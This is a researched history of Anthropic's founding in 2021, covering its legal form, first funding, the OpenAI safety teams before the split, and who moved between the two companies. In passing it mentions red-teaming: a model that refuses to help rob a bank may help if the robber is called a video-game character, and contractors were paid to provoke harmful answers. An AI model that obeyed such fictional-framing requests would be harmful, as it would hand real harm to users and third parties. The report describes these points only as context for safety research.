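# Anthropic's First Staff: The 2021 Founding Cohort and First-Year Hiring

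## What was Anthropic in 2021, and how can its first staff be described?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for Claude, its family of language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which can then answer questions and write prose or code). It was started in January 2021 by a group who had just left OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models. They wanted an organisation devoted entirely to building large models and studying how to make them safe.

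Anthropic had no product during its first year, January 2021 to January 2022. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with the company's president and her brother, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei was still describing research and development as "what we're doing now". Products might come "down the road". *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot by the summer of 2022, but held the chatbot back, partly for fear that other labs would rush to release their own. It formally introduced Claude in March 2023. Since the company had no customers in its first year, one would expect the early staff to be mostly researchers and engineers, plus a few people to handle operations.

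### Legal form and first funding

Anthropic incorporated on 26 January 2021, according to Zawya's company-data page *Anthropic PBC*. It registered in California on 3 February, according to public records cited in AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives May 2021 as the founding date, probably because the company first announced its funding that month.

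The founders began by organising the company in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later versions referred instead to the long-term benefit of humanity.

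The duty is fairly light. As AI Business explained at the time, a Delaware company of this type has to tell its stockholders every other year that it is working for the public benefit, and nobody audits or certifies the claim. Daniela Amodei valued the legal form mostly as protection. She said that if Anthropic built a model, judged it unsafe and kept it off the market, shareholders could not successfully sue over the lost profit. Her brother thought the form mattered more as a signal, because it told investors and employees in advance what to expect. She also said that prospective employees saw it as a point in the company's favour. This is an employer's recollection, but it suggests that the form had some effect on who applied.

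On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of investment, of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor and co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors were James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a funder since renamed Polaris Ventures) and others whom the company did not name. Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research", and it was hiring "researchers, engineers, and operational experts". Operations staff were therefore part of the plan from the start, although they are the hardest people to find in the record.

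### Four kinds of work

Daniela Amodei described the training of large models as the central pillar of the company's research, with safety research wrapped around every project like a helix. Four kinds of work recur among the first staff: scaling laws, reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability and training infrastructure. Other staff studied the effects of language models on society, worked on policy or handled administration.

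Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. The error, or "loss", measures how badly the model predicts the next word, and size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. In Dario Amodei's spoken example, each doubling of the size lowers the loss by 0.1, so a model eight times as large would have a loss 0.3 lower. This is a simplification, since published scaling laws are usually power laws, in which each doubling removes a fixed share of the error. With these formulas, a team can train several small models cheaply, fit a curve to their losses and estimate how well a large model would perform before paying to train it.

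Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes how a model behaves after its initial training on text. Amodei illustrated the need for it with the example of the mayor of Paris. The initial training rewards only plausible prediction, so a model that hasn't learned the mayor's name may invent one that sounds French. In RLHF, people compare answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from those marks to predict which answer a person would prefer, and its scores guide further training of the first model. If the raters keep choosing the true name or "I don't know" over an invented name, the first model becomes more likely to answer that way. The results depend heavily on which questions the raters ask. Amodei pointed out that a model that refuses to help rob a bank might still help a user who says the robber is a character in a video game.

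The numbers in a neural network are set by training, and looking at them does not reveal what they are for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what each of a network's internal parts computes. Suppose a story mentions a "Mrs Pellworth", a name that occurs nowhere in the training data. When "Mrs" comes up again, a good language model will predict "Pellworth", which it can only have got from earlier in the story. Researchers want to find the components that locate the first "Mrs" and copy what came after it. When Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round in 2022, it reported that it had mathematically reverse engineered the behaviour of small language models and had begun to understand where pattern matching in large ones comes from.

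Training infrastructure is the software and computer clusters needed to train one large model across many processors. The biggest models do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so engineers split the model and its data over many chips, keep the chips exchanging results, and save copies along the way so that one broken machine does not destroy weeks of work. Amodei also counted the large models themselves as infrastructure. He argued that a freshly trained model is a bit like the cluster or the office, in that any organisation would need it, and that what people then build on top decides whether the result is safe. This can be disputed, because building larger models is not neutral if it pushes competitors to build larger ones still. Amodei accepted part of this point when his interviewer raised it, and said Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the state of the art without racing ahead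 of other labs.

### Why safety research could become experimental

Empirical safety research means experimenting on existing models rather than making mathematical or conceptual arguments about future ones. Several of Anthropic's founders had published experiments on learning from human preferences before OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020. But researchers who worried about very capable, general systems had no such system to test, and much of their work was reasoning about what one might do. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that models with even some of the worrying properties had appeared only in "the last couple years", and perhaps had not existed five years earlier.

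Amodei had particular properties of large language models in mind. The models are open-ended, so a user can raise any subject and the developers cannot know in advance how the model will respond. In his example, hundreds of people might use a model for days before anyone asks about cricket, and until then nobody knows whether it has good information on the subject, false information or none. If the subject is neo-Nazism instead, not knowing becomes a safety problem. The models also knew more than their testers in some narrow areas.

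Models of different sizes also go wrong in different ways. Daniela Amodei said that small models wander incoherently when someone repeats a question, while larger ones give a credible but false answer and then keep justifying it. She added that this involves no intention to deceive. Some abilities also appear suddenly as models grow. By her brother's rough figures, a model with five billion parameters always fails to add two- or three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets them right 70 or 80 per cent of the time, even though the loss falls smoothly between those sizes. He called existing models a "laboratory" where people who fear a sudden jump in the abilities of future AI could study a small jump of this kind.

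The argument is weakest where it moves from present models to future ones. Amodei said he did not know whether the analogy was right, and he warned against naive extrapolation. He also expected future systems to differ in training as well as size. Experiments on a GPT-3-like model provide good evidence about that model and practice in finding and fixing faults, but in 2021 it was still unclear how much they revealed about a far more capable system with a different design.

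Anthropic's approach required a large model to experiment on, so from the start the company needed people who could build one, whereas a group that works by conceptual argument can get by with a handful of theorists. In the founders' view, an engineer who kept a cluster running was doing work that safety research depended on. Someone who sees scaling mainly as a source of danger would classify the same work as capabilities. Any count of "safety researchers" therefore depends on which view the person counting holds, so it is better to record what people did.

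### Describing a hiring profile

A hiring profile is the mix of training, previous work, function and route of entry in a group of staff, or the mix that an employer asks for in its job adverts. Although each of these four dimensions is harder to record than it sounds, Anthropic's first staff can be compared on them with OpenAI's pre-2021 safety teams, which worked on human feedback, interpretability and related questions.

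Training means what a person studied. The podcast's host introduced Dario Amodei as holding a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton. Amodei said he studied physics as an undergraduate and then moved to computational neuroscience, and that many of the founders were "current or former physicists". These descriptions are all accurate, so a table of academic fields could reasonably list him under biophysics, physics or computational neuroscience.

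Previous work covers all the jobs a person held before Anthropic. Daniela Amodei worked for the US Congress, then joined the payments company Stripe when it had about 40 people, and then moved to OpenAI, where she was vice president of safety and policy. Recording only OpenAI, her last employer, would leave out the experience of a fast-growing start-up that she brought to running a new one.

A person's function is what they do in the organisation, and it need not follow from their training or past jobs. Jack Clark, for example, was a technology journalist before he became OpenAI's policy director.

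Route of entry is how a person came to join Anthropic. The founding cohort consists of the former OpenAI employees who were at Anthropic in its first months, whether or not anyone calls them co-founders. Outside hires had never worked at OpenAI, but they could easily be old colleagues of a founder. According to Daniela Amodei, most of Anthropic's employees in early 2022 had worked together before in some form, at Google's AI group Google Brain, at OpenAI, in universities or in start-ups. A list of former employers would not show who had worked together.

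### What the evidence can support

Anthropic has never needed to publish a staff list for 2021, so any account of the first staff has to combine several partial records.

Author lists on research papers are the richest of these sources. Anthropic has described its policy as "releasing a steady stream of safety-oriented research", and each paper records names and a date. However, people in recruitment, finance or office management rarely appear as authors, so a count from papers overstates the share of researchers on the staff. Papers also come out months after the work, which makes it hard to tell exactly when someone joined, and they can include collaborators whom the company never employed. Some papers have contribution statements that list who did what. These are the best evidence of people's roles, though each covers only one project.

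Press lists were written closer to the time. In June 2021 AI Business named the two Amodeis, nine other people from OpenAI and one outsider, Andrew Jones, the founder of Cartograph.ai. But it listed only people whose move was already public, and it left out the co-founders Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, a large omission for such a small company. Some of its job descriptions also refer to earlier jobs. For example, it called Tom Brown "lead GPT-3 engineer", which describes his work at OpenAI rather than at Anthropic.

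Job adverts and recruiting posts, including a long one from 2021, mix facts about the existing team with hopes for future hires, and an advert for an engineer does not prove that the company hired one. Interviews with the founders need similar care. Part of the 2022 podcast was about careers at Anthropic, and the Amodeis had good reason to present the team as close-knit and welcoming.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic counts seven co-founders, the Amodeis and five others. This is the latest and most formal of the documents, and because a company has strong legal reasons to be accurate in such a filing, it is the natural authority on who holds the title. But the count dates from 2026 and covers only co-founders, and many people who worked at Anthropic in 2021 never had that title.

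These records, like every count of Anthropic's first staff, leave out the contractors it paid to provoke bad answers from its models. Anthropic used this work to find out how the models could go wrong, and hired some of the contractors through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Daniela Amodei recalled that the company's own scientists tended to ask a model how it would take over the world, while the contractors asked how to poison a neighbour's dog. The contractors were exposing failures that the scientists had not thought to look for.

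## Whom had OpenAI's safety teams hired before the split?

In the autumn of 2018 OpenAI had a single safety team of about six people, with a couple more about to start. Daniel Ziegler, the team's first research engineer, gave that figure in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), a podcast interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The other guest, Catherine Olsson, who had worked on OpenAI's video-game projects before moving to Google Brain, called the group "Dario's team". Most of the team's projects had one or one and a half researchers, but a newer project, which applied human feedback to language models, had about four people.

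By May 2020 OpenAI had at least four safety teams. Danny Hernandez, a research scientist on the Foresight team, described them in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Reflection, under Paul Christiano, worked on learning from human feedback. Clarity worked on interpretability. Foresight measured trends in machine learning and tried to understand the science behind them. The fourth team studied safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. Hernandez's example was a cleaning robot that has to find its way around a house without breaking a vase.

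### How large the teams were

The Reflection team is the easiest to count. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (Christiano, 2020), a recruiting post from October of that year, put it at seven people. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) gave the same number for the end of 2020 and said the seven had co-written *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Hilton worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and two of its top executives reviewed his draft. In 2026 he added a warning that many of his claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leadership tends to mislead. The headcount is still reliable, because the 2020 paper lists seven of its nine authors as the Reflection team.

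Chris Olah, who had announced his move from Google at about the time of Ziegler's interview, led the interpretability work. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the "Circuits" series in the online journal Distill, is the best guide to his team's size. It has six authors, all at OpenAI, and credits the thinking of "the entire Clarity team". The bibliography site ML Anthology lists nine authors for the whole series, but that is a poor measure of the team's size because Circuits was an open collaboration that outsiders could join through a chat channel, and one of the three additional authors, Chelsea Voss, was on Reflection. Six is a reasonable estimate for early 2020, though nobody at OpenAI seems to have given that figure for the team's staff.

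Hernandez said that Foresight had three physicists and was "mostly ex-physicists", while he himself had come from data science. He gave no total, but if he meant "mostly" literally, the team had four or five people.

Those estimates add up to 17 or 18 people, excluding safe exploration, for which there is no figure. The sum is rough because the three counts come from different months. Hilton's estimate of 30 alignment researchers doesn't apply because it describes OpenAI in August 2022, after the split.

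### Whether scaling research was safety work

Hernandez named *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) as one of Foresight's papers, which places the scaling research inside a safety team. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led that research, but Hernandez did not say who managed Foresight. Kaplan's position was unusual because he listed Johns Hopkins University as an affiliation alongside OpenAI.

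On the organisation chart, then, the answer is fairly clear. Foresight also did work one would expect of a safety group. It produced measurements that it hoped governments would adopt, and it answered technical questions from OpenAI's policy staff. But Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data, which is useful to anyone trying to build a more capable model. When Koehler asked whether safety was separate from capabilities, Hernandez conceded that better prediction helps with both. He thought it was more useful to ask how much effort a developer puts into each.

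Hilton's narrower account of who was working on alignment at the time of the split includes Reflection and the interpretability researchers but leaves out Foresight, where the physicists were. This affects any comparison with Anthropic. Physics looks like an ordinary background for OpenAI safety staff if Foresight is included, but there is otherwise little evidence that the safety teams recruited physicists at all. It seems best to keep both versions and to treat the broader one as the closer match to how OpenAI organised itself in 2020.

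### The authors of three papers

The three papers on summarisation, circuits and scaling laws provide a sample of the people who did this work. Some background comes from other sources. Filan (2021), a podcast interviewer, introduced Christiano as having finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, and Tang, Clark and Brockman described Tom Brown's earlier jobs in *Team update*, an OpenAI staff announcement. A blank cell in the table means that these sources give no details, though the person may have made them public elsewhere.

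| Paper | Authors | Training | Work before OpenAI | Part in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Paul Christiano | Doctorate in learning theory | | Led the Reflection team |
| | Daniel Ziegler | Computer science at MIT | | Reflection team |
| | Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu | | | Reflection team |
| | Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss | | | Reflection team, full time for most of the project |
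| | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics | | Co-author from outside the team |
| | Alec Radford | | | Co-author from outside the team |
| Olah and colleagues | Chris Olah | | Interpretability research at Google | Research, mentoring, most of the writing |
| | Nick Cammarata | | | Research, infrastructure, revising the text |
| | Ludwig Schubert | | | Research and infrastructure |
| | Gabriel Goh | | | Research |
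| | Michael Petrov, Shan Carter | | | Infrastructure |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Jared Kaplan | | Johns Hopkins University (still affiliated) | Joint lead |
| | Sam McCandlish | | | Joint lead |
| | Tom Henighan | Experimental physics | | Experiments on LSTMs, an older network design |
| | Tom Brown | Computational cognitive science at MIT | Helped start Grouper, a social start-up, and ran its technology; built server software at MoPub, an advertising company | Model code |
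| | Rewon Child, Scott Gray | | | Model code |
| | Alec Radford | | | Model code and text data |
| | Jeff Wu, Benjamin Chess | | | Text data |
| | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics | | Guidance |

The papers list 25 names, but Amodei, Radford and Wu each appear on both language-model papers, so there are 22 authors. The table gives training or earlier work for seven of them, which is too few for a percentage. The seven are also hardly typical, since most of them led projects or appeared on podcasts. Five have an entry under training, and only Christiano's doctorate is in the theory of machine learning. Amodei and Henighan came from physics or biophysics, Brown had studied cognitive science, and Ziegler's degree was in general computer science. These five are enough to show that a machine-learning doctorate was not a condition of entry.

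The staff's roles are better documented. Of the scaling laws paper's ten authors, six supplied the model code or text used in the experiments, three led the research or ran experiments, and one gave guidance. On the interpretability paper, four people did research and four built tools, with Cammarata and Schubert doing both. In both groups, at least as many people did engineering as research. The summarisation paper has no such breakdown, but Christiano's recruiting post provides some of the missing information.

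If Foresight had only four or five members, most of the scaling paper's ten authors must have belonged to other parts of OpenAI, since Hernandez was in Foresight and is not an author. The author list is therefore better evidence of what a scaling project required than of whom a safety team had hired.

### What the teams asked for

In 2018 the safety team had just opened a job for a general software engineer who needed no machine learning experience. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that the person would build a website to collect training data from people, make the training software run faster and keep track of the many experiments. Olsson said that a good software engineer could start straight away in some areas of safety research, but that others still needed someone to work out the questions.

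Ziegler had to write working machine-learning code quickly in his OpenAI interview, and he believed he got the job mainly because he did well at it. He had studied computer science at MIT, where his research involved proving mathematically that a file system would never lose data. He then started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford and went on leave after two weeks. Later he spent about six weeks preparing for the interview. He read one or two papers a day from a list of some fifty compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on the safety team, and rebuilt a handful of the systems they described until his versions worked.

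Ziegler guessed that about three quarters of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running experiments and fixing bugs. Once he arrived, Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, could hand over some of that work and spend more time on ideas. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have gone without another engineer for at least six months.

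Engineers were still scarce in 2020. Hernandez said that Foresight "really" needed research engineers, who build software for running many experiments quickly or can reliably reproduce other people's results. He expected research scientists to do more theoretical work and more often have doctorates, though he described the two roles as ends of a spectrum. Foresight's two theoretical physicists were closer to the scientist end, while Henighan, the experimental physicist, was closer to the engineer end.

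Christiano's post of October 2020 is the nearest thing to a full safety advert from this period. It offered two roles, machine-learning engineer and machine-learning researcher, and a single list of tasks for both:

- writing and maintaining code for new ways of training large language models
- overseeing training runs and working out why a model was learning badly
- designing experiments
- building software to distribute work to about 70 people who gave feedback on the models
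- helping to decide what the team should work on

Most members did only some of these tasks. Christiano put 60 per cent of the team's current work into extending human feedback to tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarising a text they don't have time to read. Another 20 per cent went into applying simpler methods to OpenAI's commercial service, and 20 per cent into conceptual research and experiments with human debates. Since that last share included experiments, pure theory can have taken up only a small part of the team's time.

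The post lists no required degree or publication record, though any formal requirements would have been on the separate application pages it linked to for each role. When a reader asked whether strong engineers and mathematicians with no background in machine learning should apply, Christiano answered that a machine learning background was "very helpful". He welcomed engineers who wanted to learn, but made no promises about how well the team would handle their applications in that round. This is a little stricter than the 2018 opening. The team expected to hire only one or two people over the coming months, so it could be selective.

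Christiano also wanted people who were "excited to work on alignment", and he pitched the job to readers who already worried about existential risk from AI. The teams probably did look for people who shared that concern. Ziegler had come to the subject through effective altruism, and Henighan applied after hearing an 80,000 Hours podcast. But both examples come from interviews by 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to make this career move and so naturally hears from those who made it.

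Some people joined without answering an advert. Hernandez had been an early data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch and had advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on forecasting. He met someone at OpenAI, they talked more and more often, and that person became his manager, without there ever being a job description for his post. Christiano and Olsson both joined full time after internships, according to Tang and colleagues. OpenAI also ran a Fellows programme, which Hernandez recommended to people with a technical career or a doctorate in another field who had spent a few months teaching themselves machine learning. The adverts are therefore a better guide to the skills the teams were short of than to how their members had arrived.

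### What the teams could borrow

Reflection's seven members could not have produced the summarisation paper by themselves. Their method started from existing GPT-3-style language models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters in the main experiments. The acknowledgements name eleven people who helped with the models and computing. Ben Mann, Tom Brown, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah trained and evaluated the models. Six more people, along with "many others", improved and maintained the computing infrastructure, and Scott Gray wrote fast GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on its chips. A similar group outside OpenAI would have had to hire people for this work or find the models and machines elsewhere.

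The computing was expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement-learning stage of their 6.7-billion-parameter model, equivalent to running one graphics chip for most of a year. That figure excludes the computing used to create the original model.

Others made smaller contributions. Carter, from Clarity, worked on the paper's main diagram, and Gretchen Krueger helped write the document describing the model and its limits. Christiano argued that selling access to GPT-3 also helped, because it gave OpenAI a commercial reason to want a model that tried to help its users and let his team test its ideas in a real product.

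Reflection had to build its own system for collecting human judgements, and its training data took thousands of hours of labelling. The team found workers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, but the researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work. As a result, the workers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of a set of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Software for managing these workers was still one of the main tasks in Christiano's post, so the team needed this engineering skill in-house.

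Clarity depended much less on OpenAI's large models. The team mainly studied InceptionV1, an existing image-recognition network, so it did not need to train a new one. It did need software for looking inside the network, which four of the team's six authors helped build. Interpretability was probably the easiest of the three lines of work to take elsewhere, at least while it dealt with small image models.

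Recruiting and security are harder to assess. The safety teams could draw candidates from the Fellows programme without having to organise it themselves, but there are no figures for how many fellows they took. Hilton mentions a Security team at OpenAI in 2022. It is unknown how many people protected the company's models and computers in 2020, or how much of their time went to the safety teams.

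## Who left OpenAI for Anthropic, and who counts as a founder?

At least 14 people on Anthropic's staff during its first year had worked at OpenAI. The company counts seven of them as co-founders, and an eighth, Ben Mann, is often called one too. Published totals differ mostly because some writers counted founders and others counted everyone known to have moved from OpenAI.

### Seven founders or eight

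In its 2026 filing, Anthropic listed the first members of the Founder LLC as Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". The seven formed this company to hold a special voting share. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) names the other five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah.

Lists of eight founders also include Mann, who helped develop GPT-3. According to a footnote on page 248 of the filing, he is "often referred to as a co-founder" and has been part of Anthropic since January 2021. But he does not belong to the Founder LLC, and under the same footnote, "co-founders" elsewhere in the filing does not include him. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder and that his role had not changed.

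Anthropic has been inconsistent about who counts as a founder. At a Bloomberg event in 2024, Dario Amodei said there were seven founders, and the company's video "A conversation with our cofounders" featured seven people that December. But on 14 October 2026, twelve days before the filing, Anthropic called Mann a co-founder when it opened its Singapore office.

The 2024 examples show that the figure of seven predates the filing. But the filing's definition depends on who belongs to the Founder LLC, which concerns control of the company in 2026, so the definition is an uncertain guide to who founded Anthropic in January 2021. Mann was already there then, and it is unclear why the other seven form a group without him.

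Nobody seems to have published a full list of founders at the time. In June 2021 AI Business credited only the two Amodeis with founding the company. The previous December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wished Dario Amodei "and his co-founders" well without naming or counting them. One hint of a group of seven from those weeks is a photo caption in Singh, which says Amodei and six colleagues celebrated their last day at OpenAI on a video call. The caption does not name the six, so they may not be the other founders.

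### What the founders' shares suggest

The seven co-founders own almost equal stakes in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, took the number of shares each held on 30 September 2026 from the filing. Brown had the most, at 244.2 million, and McCandlish had the fewest, at 231.8 million, about 5 per cent less. The other five each had between 240.6 and 242.9 million. Together the seven held about a tenth of the company, or roughly 1.4 per cent each.

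Dario Amodei, the chief executive, ranked only sixth. He would have ranked first if the count had included another 4.6 million shares that he had put into donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving). Each co-founder's total also includes recent awards of 2,185,400 share options and 639,500 restricted stock units (promises of future shares) that were available or due within 60 days.

Holdings this even are hard to explain unless the seven started with equal or nearly equal stakes. Seniority at OpenAI cannot have decided the split, because a vice president, a policy director and a university professor with a second job at OpenAI all ended up with about the same amount. The equal awards also suggest the company kept treating the seven as one group.

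This evidence is indirect, however. The figures come from more than five years after the founding, and by then the founders could have sold shares, given them away or received new ones. The filing's ownership table also leaves out Mann, whose stake could be much smaller than the others' or about the same size, so the table cannot show whether the original split excluded him.

### From eleven names to fourteen

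The AI Business list had 11 people: five of the seven co-founders (the Amodeis, Brown, Clark and McCandlish), Mann, Amanda Askell, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph, Kamal Ndousse and Catherine Olsson. Adding the other two co-founders, Olah and Kaplan, brings the total to 13.

Danny Hernandez, the Foresight researcher, is the fourteenth. He is an author on Anthropic's first papers, and the podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as an early researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The date of his move does not seem to be public, so he may have arrived some months after the rest. Fourteen may be an undercount, because these records could easily miss administrative staff.

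A blank cell in the table means that no reliable public record turned up.

| Person | Co-founder? | Last role at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | First role at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Yes | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | President |
| Tom Brown | Yes | Lead engineer on GPT-3 | Late 2020 | |
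| Jack Clark | Yes | Policy director | Late 2020 | |
| Jared Kaplan | Yes | Researcher, probably as a consultant | Late 2020 | |
| Sam McCandlish | Yes | Research lead | Late 2020 | |
| Chris Olah | Yes | Head of interpretability research | Late 2020 | |
| Ben Mann | Sometimes | Technical staff | December 2020 or January 2021 | |
| Tom Henighan | No | Technical staff | December 2020 or January 2021 | |
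| Nicholas Joseph | No | Technical staff | January 2021 | |
| Amanda Askell | No | Research scientist in ethics and policy | February 2021 | Member of technical staff |
| Kamal Ndousse | No | Technical staff | By June 2021 | |
| Danny Hernandez | No | Research scientist on Foresight | | |
| Catherine Olsson | No | Research engineer | By autumn 2018 | |

Many of the OpenAI roles come from AI Business, whose job descriptions are sometimes ambiguous. There are better sources for some people. Olah wrote on his personal website, *Christopher Olah*, that he had led interpretability research at OpenAI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in *Amanda Askell*, described Askell as a research scientist in ethics and policy.

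The last column is nearly empty because Anthropic's earliest job titles are rarely public. The Amodeis certainly held their listed titles by early 2022. Askell's comes from Humantic AI's *Amanda Askell*, an automatically generated career profile that gives her start date as March 2021. Brown is now chief compute officer and McCandlish chief architect, but titles at a company with thousands of employees are a poor guide to what either man did in a team of about a dozen.

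### When they left

Dario Amodei's departure is the best documented. OpenAI (2020) announced it on 29 December and said staff had been told at a meeting earlier that month.

Much of the timing for the others comes from *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a discussion that began on the forum LessWrong the same day. Participants noted that Clark and Olah had announced their own exits on Twitter, and passed on a report from the writer Gwern that Brown, McCandlish, Henighan and Mann had left. One participant checked LinkedIn profiles and found that Daniela Amodei had apparently left in December, Joseph in January and Askell in February. All of this is second-hand, but it dates from within weeks of the events, and Askell's date matches her Humantic AI profile.

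Later reports disagree slightly about when the co-founders left OpenAI. Palazzolo (2026), in The Information's organisation chart of Anthropic, says all seven left in 2020, while Dina says Mann left with the group in 2021. Both could be roughly right, since someone who resigned in December might have stayed on the payroll into January. AI Business reported that most of the eleven people it covered left between December and January.

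The moves from OpenAI to Anthropic happened quickly but not all at once. Several people had left OpenAI before Anthropic legally existed, and Askell left after its incorporation in late January. Not everyone who left OpenAI that winter joined Anthropic. Jacob Jackson left at about the same time to work on his own project, Same Energy.

### Two people who did not simply change employers

Olsson did not come straight from OpenAI, although AI Business included her under a headline about eleven employees leaving. She was at Google Brain by autumn 2018. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019) reports that she joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in January 2019 to work on risks from advanced AI. She was still there in July 2020, when *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins, 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, described her as a funder of technical research.

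She still belongs to the founding cohort, but she came to Anthropic by a different route. At Open Philanthropy she interviewed applicants for an AI fellowship for doctoral students, and she told Levine that each of them had a different view of where the field was going. Through those interviews she would have met an unusually wide range of young researchers, which is useful to a company about to start hiring.

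Kaplan's case is different because OpenAI was never his only employer. He had been a professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2012 and joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2019, according to the wiki biography *Jared Kaplan*. A profile generated by Lessie AI lists him as a research consultant at OpenAI from January 2019 to December 2020 and says he kept his Johns Hopkins post throughout. An automatically generated profile is weak evidence for exact dates or titles, but this arrangement fits his two affiliations on the scaling laws paper. He probably remained a professor when he left OpenAI and only changed his outside job.

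Excluding Olsson, 13 people seem to have moved directly from OpenAI to Anthropic. The evidence is weakest for Hernandez, whose dates are missing, and for Ndousse, whose OpenAI job is sourced to the same press list that was out of date about Olsson.

### Why they left

The founders' public explanation was mild. Dario Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" had told the company that their new project would probably involve less product development and more research. He thanked Altman at the staff meeting and said that he and his colleagues shared OpenAI's goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Daniela Amodei was similarly positive in the 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, where she described making a focused research bet with a small group who agreed on how to approach AI and its safety.

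OpenAI and the people leaving it were making opposite choices about how close research should be to a commercial product. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, paid access to its language models, a few months earlier. When it announced Amodei's departure, it also said it would integrate research, product and safety more closely, and it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. Altman insisted that the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger", so in public the two sides still agreed about the goal.

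Journalists have since described a sharper conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that the group left partly because they feared that OpenAI under Altman was focusing too much on commercial products and giving less weight to safety research. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) attributes Dario Amodei's exit to disagreements over how to develop AI safely. The introduction to Karen Hao's 2026 article for the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai traces his exit to a deep-rooted conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI.

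These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. For someone who believes that selling a model distracts from making it safe, a dispute about products is also a dispute about safety. The 2020 statements were farewells between people who expected to go on working together, so both sides had reason to leave out any quarrel. The later accounts came when the two companies were rivals, and it suited Anthropic to say that its founders had left on principle. There was probably a serious disagreement, but its exact subject is harder to establish.

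Nearly all of this evidence also concerns Dario Amodei or "the group". Engineers such as Joseph and Henighan may have shared his reasons, or they may have wanted to keep working with the same colleagues. The dispute cannot explain Olsson's departure, because she had left OpenAI at least two years earlier.

### Who did not come

The most important OpenAI employees who did not join Anthropic in this period were the seven members of Reflection, the human-feedback team. In August 2022, Hilton counted four of the seven still at OpenAI and none at Anthropic.

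Paul Christiano, who led the team, left OpenAI soon after the Amodeis but did not join Anthropic. By the end of 2021, Filan was introducing him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Hilton did not name the remaining two of the seven who had left OpenAI by the time of the count, or say where they had gone. Jan Leike joined OpenAI to lead its alignment work at about the time Christiano left, and did not move to Anthropic until 2024.

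Christiano's exit led one participant in the LessWrong discussion to wonder what alignment research the company still had. OpenAI kept a fair amount, since more than half of the Reflection team stayed.

The author lists of the three OpenAI papers from 2020 show how uneven the move was:

- Of the nine authors of the summarisation paper, only Dario Amodei, who was not on Reflection, became part of the founding cohort.
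- Of the six authors of *Zoom In*, the interpretability paper, only Olah did.
- Of the ten authors of the scaling laws paper, five did: Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan and McCandlish.

The interpretability figure is the least certain. The June 2021 press list does not include Olah's five co-authors, but it does not include Olah either.

Whether "the safety team" left OpenAI therefore depends on whether Foresight was a safety team. Two of its known members, Hernandez and Henighan, went to Anthropic. The team's two theoretical physicists were plausibly Kaplan and McCandlish, though Hernandez did not say so. If they were, almost all of Foresight moved. The leader of the interpretability group also went to Anthropic, but apparently few if any of his colleagues did. Nobody came from Reflection, the team that had most recently worked on human feedback at OpenAI, so Anthropic had to start its own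 human feedback work without them.

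## What had the people from OpenAI worked on?

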